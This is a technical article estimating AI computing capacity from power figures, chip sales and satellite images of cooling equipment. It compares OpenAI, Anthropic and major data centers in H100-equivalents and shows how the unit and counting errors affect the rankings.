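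Gartner expects data centers to consume 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, with AI-optimized servers accounting for 31% of it. That share is about 175 terawatt-hours, or an average draw of 20 gigawatts. Attributing the whole total to AI would overstate these servers' consumption more than threefold. If the 31% excludes the electricity used to cool the servers, AI's full share is somewhat higher.

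Epoch AI's data give a rough check on this figure. The 96 sites in its database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power capacity, which at 60% to 80% utilization is an average draw of 9 to 12 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If those sites use a similar share of the power, AI equipment worldwide draws 20 to 26 gigawatts. Gartner's 20 gigawatts is an average for all of 2026, so it should be lower than a figure for the end of the year. The agreement could be partly luck, since Epoch AI's 90% range for its coverage is 30% to 79%.

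Statistics on "AI" electricity also differ in what they count. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives separate projections for accelerated servers, which owners buy mainly for AI. The agency's 2026 analysis reports on AI-focused data centers, whose electricity consumption rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers. An AI server in an ordinary data center is counted only in the first category, so a growth rate for one category shouldn't be applied to the other.

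AI's share of data center electricity use is growing, so any fixed percentage will soon be out of date. The IEA projects that consumption by AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, while the total for all data centers roughly doubles to 950 terawatt-hours. Gartner expects AI servers to use more power than conventional servers as early as 2027.

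## How megawatts are converted into computing capacity

Converting a power figure into H100-equivalents takes two steps. Dividing a site's IT power by the IT power each chip needs gives the number of chips, and multiplying by each chip's H100e value gives the site's capacity:

H100e = IT power ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. If every chip there is a GB200, which needs about 2,090 watts including its share of the servers and switches, the site holds about 394,000 of them, or 1.0 million H100e. The same power would run only 567,000 H100s.

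### H100e per megawatt by chip

Dividing a chip's H100e value by its IT power in megawatts gives the conversion rate, H100e per megawatt. Most of the inputs in the table come from Epoch AI, including the 14% allowance for equipment outside the servers. The Rubin row applies that allowance to the 227-kilowatt maximum power of a Vera Rubin rack.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
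|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 930 W | 0.32 | 340 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,450 W | 1.00 | 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 870 W | 0.66 | 750 |
| Google TPUs, fifth generation and later | varies | varies | 1,010 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,220 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Nvidia Rubin, at maximum power | 3,590 W | 8.84 | 2,460 |

One gigawatt of IT power could therefore supply anywhere from 690,000 to almost 2.5 million H100e, depending mostly on the age of the chips. The number of H100e per megawatt roughly doubled from Nvidia's A100 to its H100, and again from the GB200 to Rubin. The H100 and Trainium2 are within 10% of each other, because a Trainium2 has two-thirds of an H100's speed but needs only 60% of the power.

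A newer chip can also provide less computing capacity per megawatt than its predecessor. The GB300 has the same 8-bit rating as the GB200 but draws 6% more power, so it provides less 8-bit capacity per megawatt. At 4 bits, however, it provides about 40% more per megawatt than the GB200.

The number of H100-equivalents (H100e) per megawatt for Nvidia's Rubin chips depends on how the owner runs them. Nvidia's plan for 40,000 Rubins in a 100-megawatt site works out to about 3,540 H100e per megawatt, but the chips would probably have to run at reduced power settings. The lower figure of 2,460 is safer for comparing Rubin with the other rows.

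The rates for Google and Amazon are less certain than those for Nvidia's older chips. To estimate IT power for TPUs, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's thermal design power by 1.74, the combined overhead of Nvidia's GB200 rack and the equipment around it. If TPU servers had the H100's overhead, Google's rate would be about 850 rather than 1,010. Amazon hasn't published official power specifications for Trainium2, so the model uses a range for that chip's rate, from 15% below the estimate to 20% above it.

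The 14% allowance is also an estimate, with a 90% range of roughly zero to 35%. The H100's rate would be 780 at the low end of that range and 580 at the high end. An error in the allowance would change every chip's rate by the same proportion, so it would affect totals but not comparisons between chips.

These rates apply to IT power. The rate per megawatt of facility power, which includes cooling, is the IT rate divided by the site's peak PUE. A GB200 site with a peak PUE of 1.4 has about 860 H100e per megawatt of facility power.

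### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI has published its total computing capacity in gigawatts. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. The figures are authoritative because they come from the company's chief financial officer, but the post doesn't define them or list any chips. Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

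The first step is to decide whether 1.9 gigawatts is IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% weight, partly because the technology industry quotes it more often and partly because the facility reading could give a surprisingly low total of just over a million H100e. In the other 10% of cases, the model divides the figure by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. It also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's number. After these adjustments, the median is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

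The next step is to estimate which chips used that power. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips came from Nvidia and that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales that year. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity on long contracts, so older chips stay in the fleet as new ones arrive. The model divides each year's new megawatts in proportion to the total power needed by all the chips of each type that Nvidia sold. If Nvidia sold a million 1,500-watt H100s and a million 1,000-watt A100s in a year, 60 of every 100 new megawatts would go to H100s and 40 to A100s.

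Chips start working some time after Nvidia records their sale, so the model uses Nvidia's sales mix from half a quarter to two quarters earlier. The cloud company CoreWeave once gave its installation time as about three months and later cut it to weeks. Many GB200 racks took months longer in early 2025 because of heat problems. Nvidia only began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer delay means that more of OpenAI's 2025 additions were older Hopper chips, which have little more than half as much computing capacity per megawatt as Blackwell chips.

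For a related estimate, Epoch AI simplifies OpenAI's fleet to 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell GPU. Applying that ratio to 1,950 megawatts gives:

| Generation | GPUs | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 681,000 | 989 MW | 681,000 |
| Blackwell | 460,000 | 961 MW | 1,163,000 |
| Total | 1.14 million | 1,950 MW | 1.84 million |

The two generations use about the same power, but Blackwell provides 63% of the computing capacity. The total is about 6% above the full model's 1.74 million, probably because the simplified fleet leaves out OpenAI's A100s and counts GB300s as GB200s.

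#### Where the uncertainty comes from

The next table changes one input at a time and scales the median of 1.74 million accordingly. The last row shows the result if the 1.9 gigawatts were facility power.

| Input | Range in the model | Resulting H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the published figure | ±34 MW | 1.71–1.77 million |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's figure | 0.90–1.20 times the stated value | 1.51–2.01 million |
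| Delay between sale and operation | 0.5–2 quarters | 1.44–2.02 million |
| Equipment outside the servers | 0–35% extra power | 1.47–1.98 million |
| Facility power instead of IT power | PUE of 1.1–1.7 | 1.02–1.58 million |

Three of the inputs matter about equally, and rounding hardly matters. The definition of the gigawatts could have the largest effect, and OpenAI could settle that question by saying which definition it used. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the full range of 1.25 to 2.19 million is narrower than it would be if every error pointed the same way.

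There is also some doubt about which chips belong in the total. Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatts probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Including them could add up to roughly 25%.

#### A check from cloud spending

OpenAI's spending provides a separate way to estimate its capacity. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from these totals how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divided by the rental price:

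H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

| End of year | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%. For 2024, the spending method gives a result 32% higher, although the ranges still overlap.

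The 2024 estimate is sensitive to the assumed rental price. If spending grew at a steady rate, OpenAI was spending roughly $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024. That would pay for about 580,000 H100e at $2.00 an hour but only 470,000 at $2.50. Both prices are plausible, because H100 rental prices fell from about $3 an hour to the low $2s between 2023 and 2024. The power estimate is also less precise for 2024, because rounding to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts could change a figure of 0.6 gigawatts by 8% but one of 1.9 gigawatts by less than 3%.

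Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI published its power capacity for the end of each year, while the spending method has to infer a year-end rate from annual totals. The spending result makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI meant IT power. Reading the 1.9 gigawatts as facility power with a PUE of 1.4 would give about 1.24 million H100e, which is well below the spending method's median. That figure is still within the method's range, so OpenAI may have meant facility power.

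#### After 2025

The assumption that OpenAI uses only Nvidia chips will be less accurate for later years. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) names AWS, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras among the company's suppliers and gives the first measured results for Jalapeño, OpenAI's own inference chip. Each type of chip needs its own factor for converting megawatts into computing capacity.

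*TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity based on AMD's MI455X. If that is IT power, it would equal about 550,000 H100e at the GB200's rate and 1.1 million at Rubin's. A better estimate would require the MI455X's dense 8-bit rating and the power draw of its servers.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

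Most data center owners don't even publish a power figure for each site, so Epoch AI often estimates one from the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's capacity to remove heat indicates how much power its computers can draw.

Analysts first identify the type of cooling equipment in satellite images and count the units and their fans. This requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. At Abilene, for instance, they found rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and recognized them as air-cooled chillers.

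A regression then converts the visible features into cooling capacity. Epoch AI fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of each unit. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models, because a fan on one doesn't correspond to the same cooling capacity as a fan on the other. The last step is:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

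The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. Suppose a site has 50 chillers that can each remove 2.2 megawatts of heat, and its cooling overhead is 1.1. Its IT power is then 100 megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.4, its facility power is 140 megawatts.

Satellite images don't show which chips a data center contains. If the owner hasn't disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes the site has the chips the owner was buying one quarter before it opened. That means B200s for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mixture of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs for a Google site that opened in early 2026. The 100-megawatt site in the example would have 121,000 H100e with GB200s but 69,000 with H100s, so a wrong guess about the chips can change the calculated capacity more than an error in the power estimate.

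#### How accurate the cooling model is

Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. But the model's estimates were very close in the two cases where Epoch AI knows the true capacity. For the Google building in Omaha, one of the two, the estimate of 210.5 megawatts nearly matched the permit.

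In other cases, Epoch AI compared the model's results with less direct evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of these reference values. Errors at new sites may be larger, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data and the largest error was higher before tuning.

The Omaha result confirms the estimate of cooling capacity but not the conversion to IT power. According to Epoch AI data, the whole Omaha site had 158 megawatts of IT power in October 2025, well below the cooling capacity of that one building. Google may have installed spare cooling towers or left room for more servers.

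Misidentifying cooling equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. When analysts mistook condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts. At the GB200's rate, that would be 1.8 million H100e, four times the roughly 450,000 that Epoch AI lists for the site in April 2026. A smaller error of this kind would be harder to notice.

When the number of chips is public, the calculation can be reversed as a check. The first phase of Colossus 2, xAI's second large site in Memphis, had 110,000 GB200s. At 2,090 watts each, they need 230 megawatts of IT power, close to the 239 megawatts in Epoch AI's data.

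### How the exchange rate changes over time

H100e per megawatt rises as owners install newer chips, so computing capacity grows faster than power. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the growth rates gives the implied gain in H100e per megawatt:

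3.3 ÷ 2.3 = about 1.4 times a year

The table combines the two datasets for the sites that set the power records.

| Date | Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW | 80,000 | 340 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW | 200,000 | 720 |
| June 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 398 MW | 300,000 | 750 |
| December 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 626 MW | 470,000 | 750 |
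| March 2026 | Amazon New Carlisle | 910 MW | 690,000 | 760 |
| Mid-2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,100,000 | 1,160 |

The number of H100e per megawatt rises in steps. New Carlisle more than doubled its power in nine months with almost no change in this ratio, because the estimates assume the same ratio for the chips Amazon added. The ratio then rose by half when Colossus 2, which uses Blackwell chips, took the power record.

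The starting point also has a large effect. From Colossus 1 in February 2025 to Colossus 2 in mid-2026, the gain is about 1.4 times a year. Starting with Google's Papillion site, which probably had older TPUs, raises the gain to 1.9 times a year.

#### How reliable the 1.4 is

The two growth rates come from different sets of sites and slightly different periods. A site with efficient chips can set a record for computing capacity without setting one for power, so the computing records are weighted toward efficient sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dates the computing analysis to June 2026 and the power analysis to September. The power analysis includes Colossus 2's expansion as a past record, while the computing analysis still treated it as a forecast and left it out of the trend.

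Both samples are small, with six records for power and ten for computing capacity. The 90% confidence interval for growth in power is 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. For computing capacity, Epoch AI reran the analysis with random errors added to the data, and most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. If power grew at the top of its range and computing capacity at the bottom of its range, H100e per megawatt would have fallen.

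A fall is unlikely, though, because most of the computing estimates come from the power estimates. If the power estimate for a site is 20% too high, its H100e estimate is usually 20% too high as well, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio mainly reflects the chips that analysts know or assume to be at each site. This makes the 1.4 less sensitive to errors in measuring power, but also less independent of the exchange rates in the first table.

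#### Comparison with earlier supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues found a similar gain for AI supercomputers that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Between 2019 and 2025, these systems' peak 16-bit operations per second per watt of facility power grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 1.43. The gain for record sites is at the top of that range.

Their use of facility power could have raised their result by including improvements in cooling, but they attribute less than 5% a year to those improvements and most of the rest to better chips. The different number formats probably matter little for Nvidia's chips, since a GB200 has about the same advantage over an H100 at 16 bits as at 8. Their longer, six-year period matters more because it covers several generations of chips, while the record sites since 2024 mostly reflect the change from Hopper to Blackwell.

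Nvidia's own chips improved at nearly the same rate over a longer period. H100e per megawatt rose from 340 for the A100 in 2020 to 2,460 for Rubin in 2026, growing by a factor of about 1.39 a year and doubling roughly every two years.

OpenAI's computing capacity has also grown faster than its power capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Over those two years its H100e rose 17-fold and its power 9.5-fold, so H100e per megawatt grew by a factor of about 1.34 a year. The 2023 estimate is very rough, since rounding alone could put the power figure of 0.2 gigawatts off by a quarter.

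#### Using the right rate for the year

A fleet's average H100e per megawatt changes more slowly than the figure for new chips, because the old chips stay in use. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 640 H100e for each megawatt it reported. In 2025 it added 1.3 gigawatts and about 1.36 million H100e, or 1,040 per megawatt. At the end of 2025, the whole fleet averaged about 920.

Using the wrong year's rate can cause a large error. Applying the 2025 average to OpenAI's 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 would give 550,000 H100e instead of 384,000. For forecasts, the 2025 average would give too low a figure. Some outside analysts expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would be 4.6 to 5.5 million H100e at the 2025 average, but 6.4 to 7.7 million if the average rises 1.4-fold.

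The trend may not continue at the same pace. Epoch AI expects the record sites of 2028 to have only about half the power that the past trend implies, but expects computing capacity to return to its trend by then. Neither trend line includes these projected sites. Meta's Hyperion data center is projected to have 1,676 megawatts and 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, or 2,200 H100e per megawatt, which is close to Rubin's rate at maximum power. The projections for New Carlisle in March 2028 imply only 880 H100e per megawatt. Both numbers depend on chips that the owners may not have ordered yet, so the power projections are probably more reliable than the H100e projections.

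## How errors in counting chips compare with errors from the unit

A total in H100-equivalents can be wrong because of errors in the conversion rate or the chip count. The chip count is often harder to determine, partly because a chip can be counted at several points between the factory and the data center.

### Sold, delivered, installed and operating

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to a customer. That customer is often a company that assembles servers, so a chip may spend weeks or months in a factory, in transit or in storage before anyone can use it. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running yet.

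By that convention, the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to come online, the operating stock was about 16 million, according to Epoch AI; if they take two, it was about 12 million. The delay matters this much because the stock tripled during 2025, so chips from the last few months made up a large share of it.

| Convention, end of 2025 | World total (H100e) | Change |
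|---|---|---|
| Sold | about 20 million | – |
| Sold, if the makers left out have 10% of the full stock | about 22 million | +11% |
| Sold, without any chips from 2022 and 2023 | about 18.4 million | −8% |
| Operating, after a one-quarter delay | about 16 million | −20% |
| Operating, after a two-quarter delay | about 12 million | −40% |

The second row is an upper limit, since Epoch's analysts think the missing makers account for less than 10%. The third row is an extreme case for retired chips, which the analysts don't subtract. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table lists about 280,000 H100e for 2022 and 1.3 million for 2023. Many of the 2023 chips are probably still in use, so retirements have most likely reduced the total by only a few percent.

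Assuming the same installation delay for every chip can also give a wrong estimate of operating compute. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and owners install the rest almost immediately. If the stock grew from 1 million to 3 million H100e in that year, about 1.67 million H100e would be operating, which is the original million plus a third of the 2 million added. Assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give only 1 million.

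Counting conventions can differ between owners in the same dataset. Epoch AI estimates most companies' fleets from sales but xAI's mainly from data centers that are already running. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5.0 million H100e, nine times the 554,000 at xAI's two Colossus sites. Probably only about 69% of Google's chips were operating, and counting only those lowers the ratio to about six. The gap between owned and operating chips was much smaller for the cloud company CoreWeave, which owned about 852,000 H100e and had deployed 781,000.

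Including announced chips can inflate a count far more. Air Street Press lists 100,128 GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems as deployed, 308,640 as installing and 1.66 million as announced. Adding all three gives a total about 21 times the deployed count. The deployed count is also far too low for the whole world, since the first phase of Colossus 2 alone had 110,000 GB200s.

### How far off the counts can be

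Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch's chip sales data span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 in either direction. The ranges are narrower for Nvidia, which publishes its revenue from AI computing products. For the third quarter of 2024, the range for H100s and H200s runs from 676,000 to 930,000 chips, a factor of 1.4. The range for Google's TPU v5e runs from 216,000 to 535,000, a factor of 2.5. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from the revenue of Broadcom, its design partner, and divides by an estimated price.

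Nvidia reported shipping 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The overcount of Hoppers partly offsets the undercount of Blackwells, leaving the model's total about 0.9 million H100e too low, or roughly 5% of the world total at the time.

The estimate for Amazon was much further off. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026, Amazon reported that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March, according to its *Changelog*. The first estimate was 1.8 times the new figure, which was below the original range.

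Two assumptions caused the error. The analysts had estimated that two Amazon campuses held 1.3 million Trainium2s, about half of Amazon's total. They later lowered the figure for the campuses to about 1.03 million, which is 74% of Amazon's 1.4 million. Their estimate for the campuses had therefore been too high by a factor of 1.26 and the assumed share too low by a factor of 1.42, which together made their estimate of the total too high by a factor of 1.8.

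The correction removed about 730,000 H100e, which is 44% of the original Trainium2 estimate but less than 4% of the world total. The new figure is still somewhat uncertain, because "landed" could mean delivered or operating and Amazon published it five weeks after the end of the year. The analysts suggest this might add an error of about 10%.

An estimate can also have nearly the right number of chips but the wrong mix of chip models. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about when Google had switched from one TPU generation to the next. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36%. A TPU v6e counts for almost five times as much as a v5e, so attributing production to one rather than the other changes the total substantially.

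Epoch AI's estimates of site power have an 80% range of a factor of 1.4 either way. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range is a factor of about 1.5 either way, so the site power estimates are about as uncertain as typical estimates of chip sales.

### Conversion errors and choices of unit

A conversion rate can be wrong because a chip's rating or power draw is uncertain. Choosing 4-bit instead of 8-bit ratings also changes the rate, but neither choice is an error. The table compares the effects of this uncertainty and the choice of rating with those of errors in the chip count.

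| Source of doubt | Type | Size, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chip sales estimate | Count | 1.5 either way |
| IT power of a site | Count | 1.5 either way |
| First Trainium2 estimate | Count | 1.8 too high |
| Huawei's 910C output in 2025, highest against lowest estimate | Count | 2.2 |
| Rating of the 910C, highest against lowest in Epoch's range | Conversion | 1.07 |
| H100e per megawatt for Trainium2 | Conversion | about 1.2 either way |
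| H100e per megawatt for a mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs | Conversion | 1.25 either way |
| TPU v6e at INT8 instead of FP8 | Choice of unit | 2 |
| Nvidia B300 at FP4 instead of FP8 | Choice of unit | 3 |

The contrast is clearest for the 910C, whose rating is disputed by only a few percent, while estimates of its 2025 output range from about 300,000 chips (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (SemiAnalysis). Once an analyst has chosen a unit, better data on the number of chips usually improves a total more than better data on their ratings.

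Changing the unit can have a larger effect than either. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s through October 2025. Using these chips' 4-bit ratings would add almost 8 million H100e and raise the world total from 20 million to about 28 million, a 40% increase. This change is as large as the drop from counting only operating chips, assuming a two-quarter delay.

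### Combining two errors

Errors in the count and the conversion rate multiply. If both are 10% too high, the total is 21% too high. But independent errors seldom reach their limits in the same direction at once, so multiplying the two limits overstates the likely error. A better method is to convert each factor to a logarithm, square it, add the squares and take the square root:

combined factor = exp(√[(ln a)² + (ln b)²])

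Here *a* and *b* are the factors by which the count and the conversion rate could be off. The method assumes the errors are independent and about equally likely to go in either direction.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is a useful example. The analysts multiplied about 1,377 megawatts of IT power by about 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e. Power takes the place of the chip count in this calculation. Its 90% range is a factor of about 1.38 either way, and the range for the conversion rate is a factor of about 1.17:

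- ln 1.38 = 0.322, and its square is 0.104
- ln 1.17 = 0.157, and its square is 0.025
- √(0.104 + 0.025) = 0.359, and exp(0.359) = 1.43

Epoch's full simulation gives a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million, also a factor of 1.43 either way. Knowing the conversion rate exactly would narrow that factor only to 1.38, while knowing the power exactly would narrow it to 1.17. Combining the errors involves squaring them, so the larger one accounts for most of the total and analysts gain little by refining the smaller one.

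### Errors that owners share

An error in a chip's conversion rate changes every owner's total for that chip by the same percentage. Suppose one company has 300,000 GB200s and another has 200,000. At 2.53 H100e per chip, they have 759,000 and 506,000 H100e. If the chips are actually standalone B200s, worth 2.27 H100e each, both totals fall by 10%, but the first company still has 1.5 times as much as the second.

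The error doesn't cancel in a comparison with a different chip. An owner of 900,000 Trainium2s has 594,000 H100e. The company with 300,000 Nvidia chips has 28% more than that if they are GB200s, but only 15% more if they are B200s. A comparison between two Nvidia fleets of different generations has the same problem, because an H100 always counts as one H100e, whatever rate is used for a GB200.

An error in a chip's conversion rate affects owners most unevenly when the chip is custom. According to Epoch AI, Google owned essentially all TPUs through 2025, and Amazon owns all Trainiums. An error in the TPU rate therefore changes almost only Google's total. Ascend chips are almost all in China, so an error in their rate changes China's total but hardly affects any other country's.

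Counting errors can also affect many owners alike. If the analysts assume too high a price for Nvidia's GPUs, they will underestimate most Nvidia customers' chip counts by a similar proportion. A delay in installation also largely cancels out when comparing companies growing at similar rates. For example, Google owned 2.2 times as much compute as Meta at the end of 2025 and had about 2.0 times as much in operation.

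Other errors push two owners' totals in opposite directions. Nvidia has disclosed roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers combined, but analysts have to estimate each customer's share. If they assign too many chips to one company, they may assign too few to another. Moving 100,000 H100e between two companies with a million each leaves their sum unchanged but gives one of them a 22% lead.

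### Testing a lead

A reported lead is larger than the combined error if:

larger total ÷ smaller total > exp(√[(ln a)² + (ln b)²])

In this test, *a* and *b* are the factors by which the two totals could be off, excluding any error they share. Both totals must use the same unit and counting convention. If *a* and *b* describe 90% ranges, a lead exactly at the threshold has about a 95% chance of being real. If each total could be off by a factor of 1.5, the larger must be almost 1.8 times the smaller to pass.

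Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives ranges for five AI developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the highest central estimate, at 1.74 million H100e. The table treats all the errors as independent.

| OpenAI compared with | Ratio | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.10 | 1.72 | Fails |
| Anthropic | 1.46 | 1.57 | Fails narrowly |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.75 | 1.77 | Fails narrowly |
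| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 2.83 | 1.35 | Passes |

Epoch AI nevertheless considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. The test alone gives about a 92% chance that OpenAI was ahead, but it leaves out that OpenAI reportedly spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic on cloud computing in 2025 and had raised about 50% more money. The two estimates also share some errors, such as the allowance for equipment outside the servers, so the true threshold is probably below 1.57. Two owners whose estimates fail the test may therefore still have different amounts of compute, but their ranges alone don't establish which has more.

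The same test can be applied to whether one data center is larger than another. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100e and OpenAI's Abilene site at 1.02 million, a lead of 9%. Both use Nvidia chips, so much of the conversion error cancels. But two sites with typical errors in their power estimates would need to differ by a factor of about 1.8 to pass. Company statements make the Colossus figure more reliable than most, but even if it were exact, a typical error at Abilene would be much larger than the 9% gap.

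The test doesn't cover the choice of unit, so analysts should repeat it in every unit that suits the question. Even with exact chip counts, which fleet is larger can depend on the unit. A fleet of 300,000 GB200s has 28% more H100e than a fleet of 900,000 Trainium2s, but the Trainium2 fleet has about 9% more memory bandwidth.

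## How the unit changes the ranking of sites and firms

For most of November 2026, the largest known AI data center was Amazon's New Carlisle campus by power and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 by computing capacity. New Carlisle had 1,037 megawatts of IT power to Colossus 2's 946, but Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e to New Carlisle's 818,000. At the end of the month, Epoch AI raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1.48 million H100e, which put it first in both units. New Carlisle and OpenAI's Abilene site still trade places, as its latest figures for the top five show:

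| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt | Rank by power | Rank by H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 | 4 | 4 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 | 5 | 5 |

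New Carlisle falls behind because it runs mostly on Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 and Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), an October expansion raised the site's rate by adding 132,000 H100e and 127 megawatts, or about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, so the new buildings probably contain a newer chip than Trainium2.

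### When two sites trade places

Suppose site A has more power than site B. Site B still has more computing capacity if:

B's H100e per megawatt ÷ A's H100e per megawatt > A's power ÷ B's power

New Carlisle has 1.26 times Abilene's power, but Abilene has 1.57 times as many H100e per megawatt, so Abilene has more computing capacity. For Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, the differences in power and in H100e per megawatt almost cancel out. Both ratios are 1.06, so the two sites are only 1,000 H100e apart.

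Site power estimates are often off by more than 26%, so New Carlisle's lead over Abilene in power is uncertain, and so is Abilene's lead in H100e. The estimate that Abilene has 1.57 times as many H100e per watt is more reliable because it depends mainly on which chips the sites have. If New Carlisle's true power is between 1 and 1.57 times Abilene's, New Carlisle ranks higher in power and Abilene ranks higher in H100e.

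Which site is largest has also depended on the unit. New Carlisle had the most power capacity from June 2025 until Colossus 2 passed it in mid-2026. During that time, according to Epoch AI, the lead in computing capacity passed from New Carlisle to Fairwater Atlanta in October 2025, back to New Carlisle in December, to Prometheus in February 2026, back to New Carlisle in March, and to Prometheus again in May.

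Newer chips will make larger reversals possible. A Trainium2 site needs 1.6 times as much power as a GB200 site to provide the same H100e, and 3.3 times as much as a site with Rubins running at maximum power. Meta's Hyperion ranks fourth among planned sites by final IT power (1,632 megawatts) but first by H100e (3.7 million) in Epoch AI's projections through April 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts planned for the second quarter of 2028, would pass Hyperion in H100e if most of its chips were Rubins.

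A planned site's rank by H100e depends on which chips it is expected to use, so the rank can change before any are installed. In October 2026, Epoch AI revised its forecast for QTS Cedar Rapids, a site in Iowa, replacing many of the expected Rubins with B300s. The site's projected compute fell from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e, and the update listed no change in its power.

The next table compares New Carlisle and Abilene in several units other than power and H100e. Abilene has 302,400 B300s, and its remaining capacity corresponds to about 100,000 GB200s. The chip count and bandwidth for New Carlisle are rough because the chips in its October expansion are uncertain.

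| Unit | New Carlisle | Abilene | Larger site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 1.2 million | about 400,000 | New Carlisle, by a factor of 3 |
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 824 MW | New Carlisle, by 26% |
| Memory bandwidth | about 3.5 million TB/s | about 3.2 million TB/s | New Carlisle, by about 10% |
| H100e at 8 bits | 818,000 | 1,019,000 | Abilene, by 25% |
| H100e at 4 bits | 818,000 | 2.8 million | Abilene, by a factor of 3.4 |

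Abilene is the better site for arithmetic-heavy work such as training, particularly if developers can use 4-bit numbers. The ratings show no clear advantage for either site in generating text, which often depends on memory bandwidth.

### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025

The same difference in chips affects comparisons between OpenAI, which mostly used Nvidia GPUs in 2025, and Anthropic, which used Trainium2s, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

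| Unit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's figure as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 1.14 million | about 1.2 million | about 106% |
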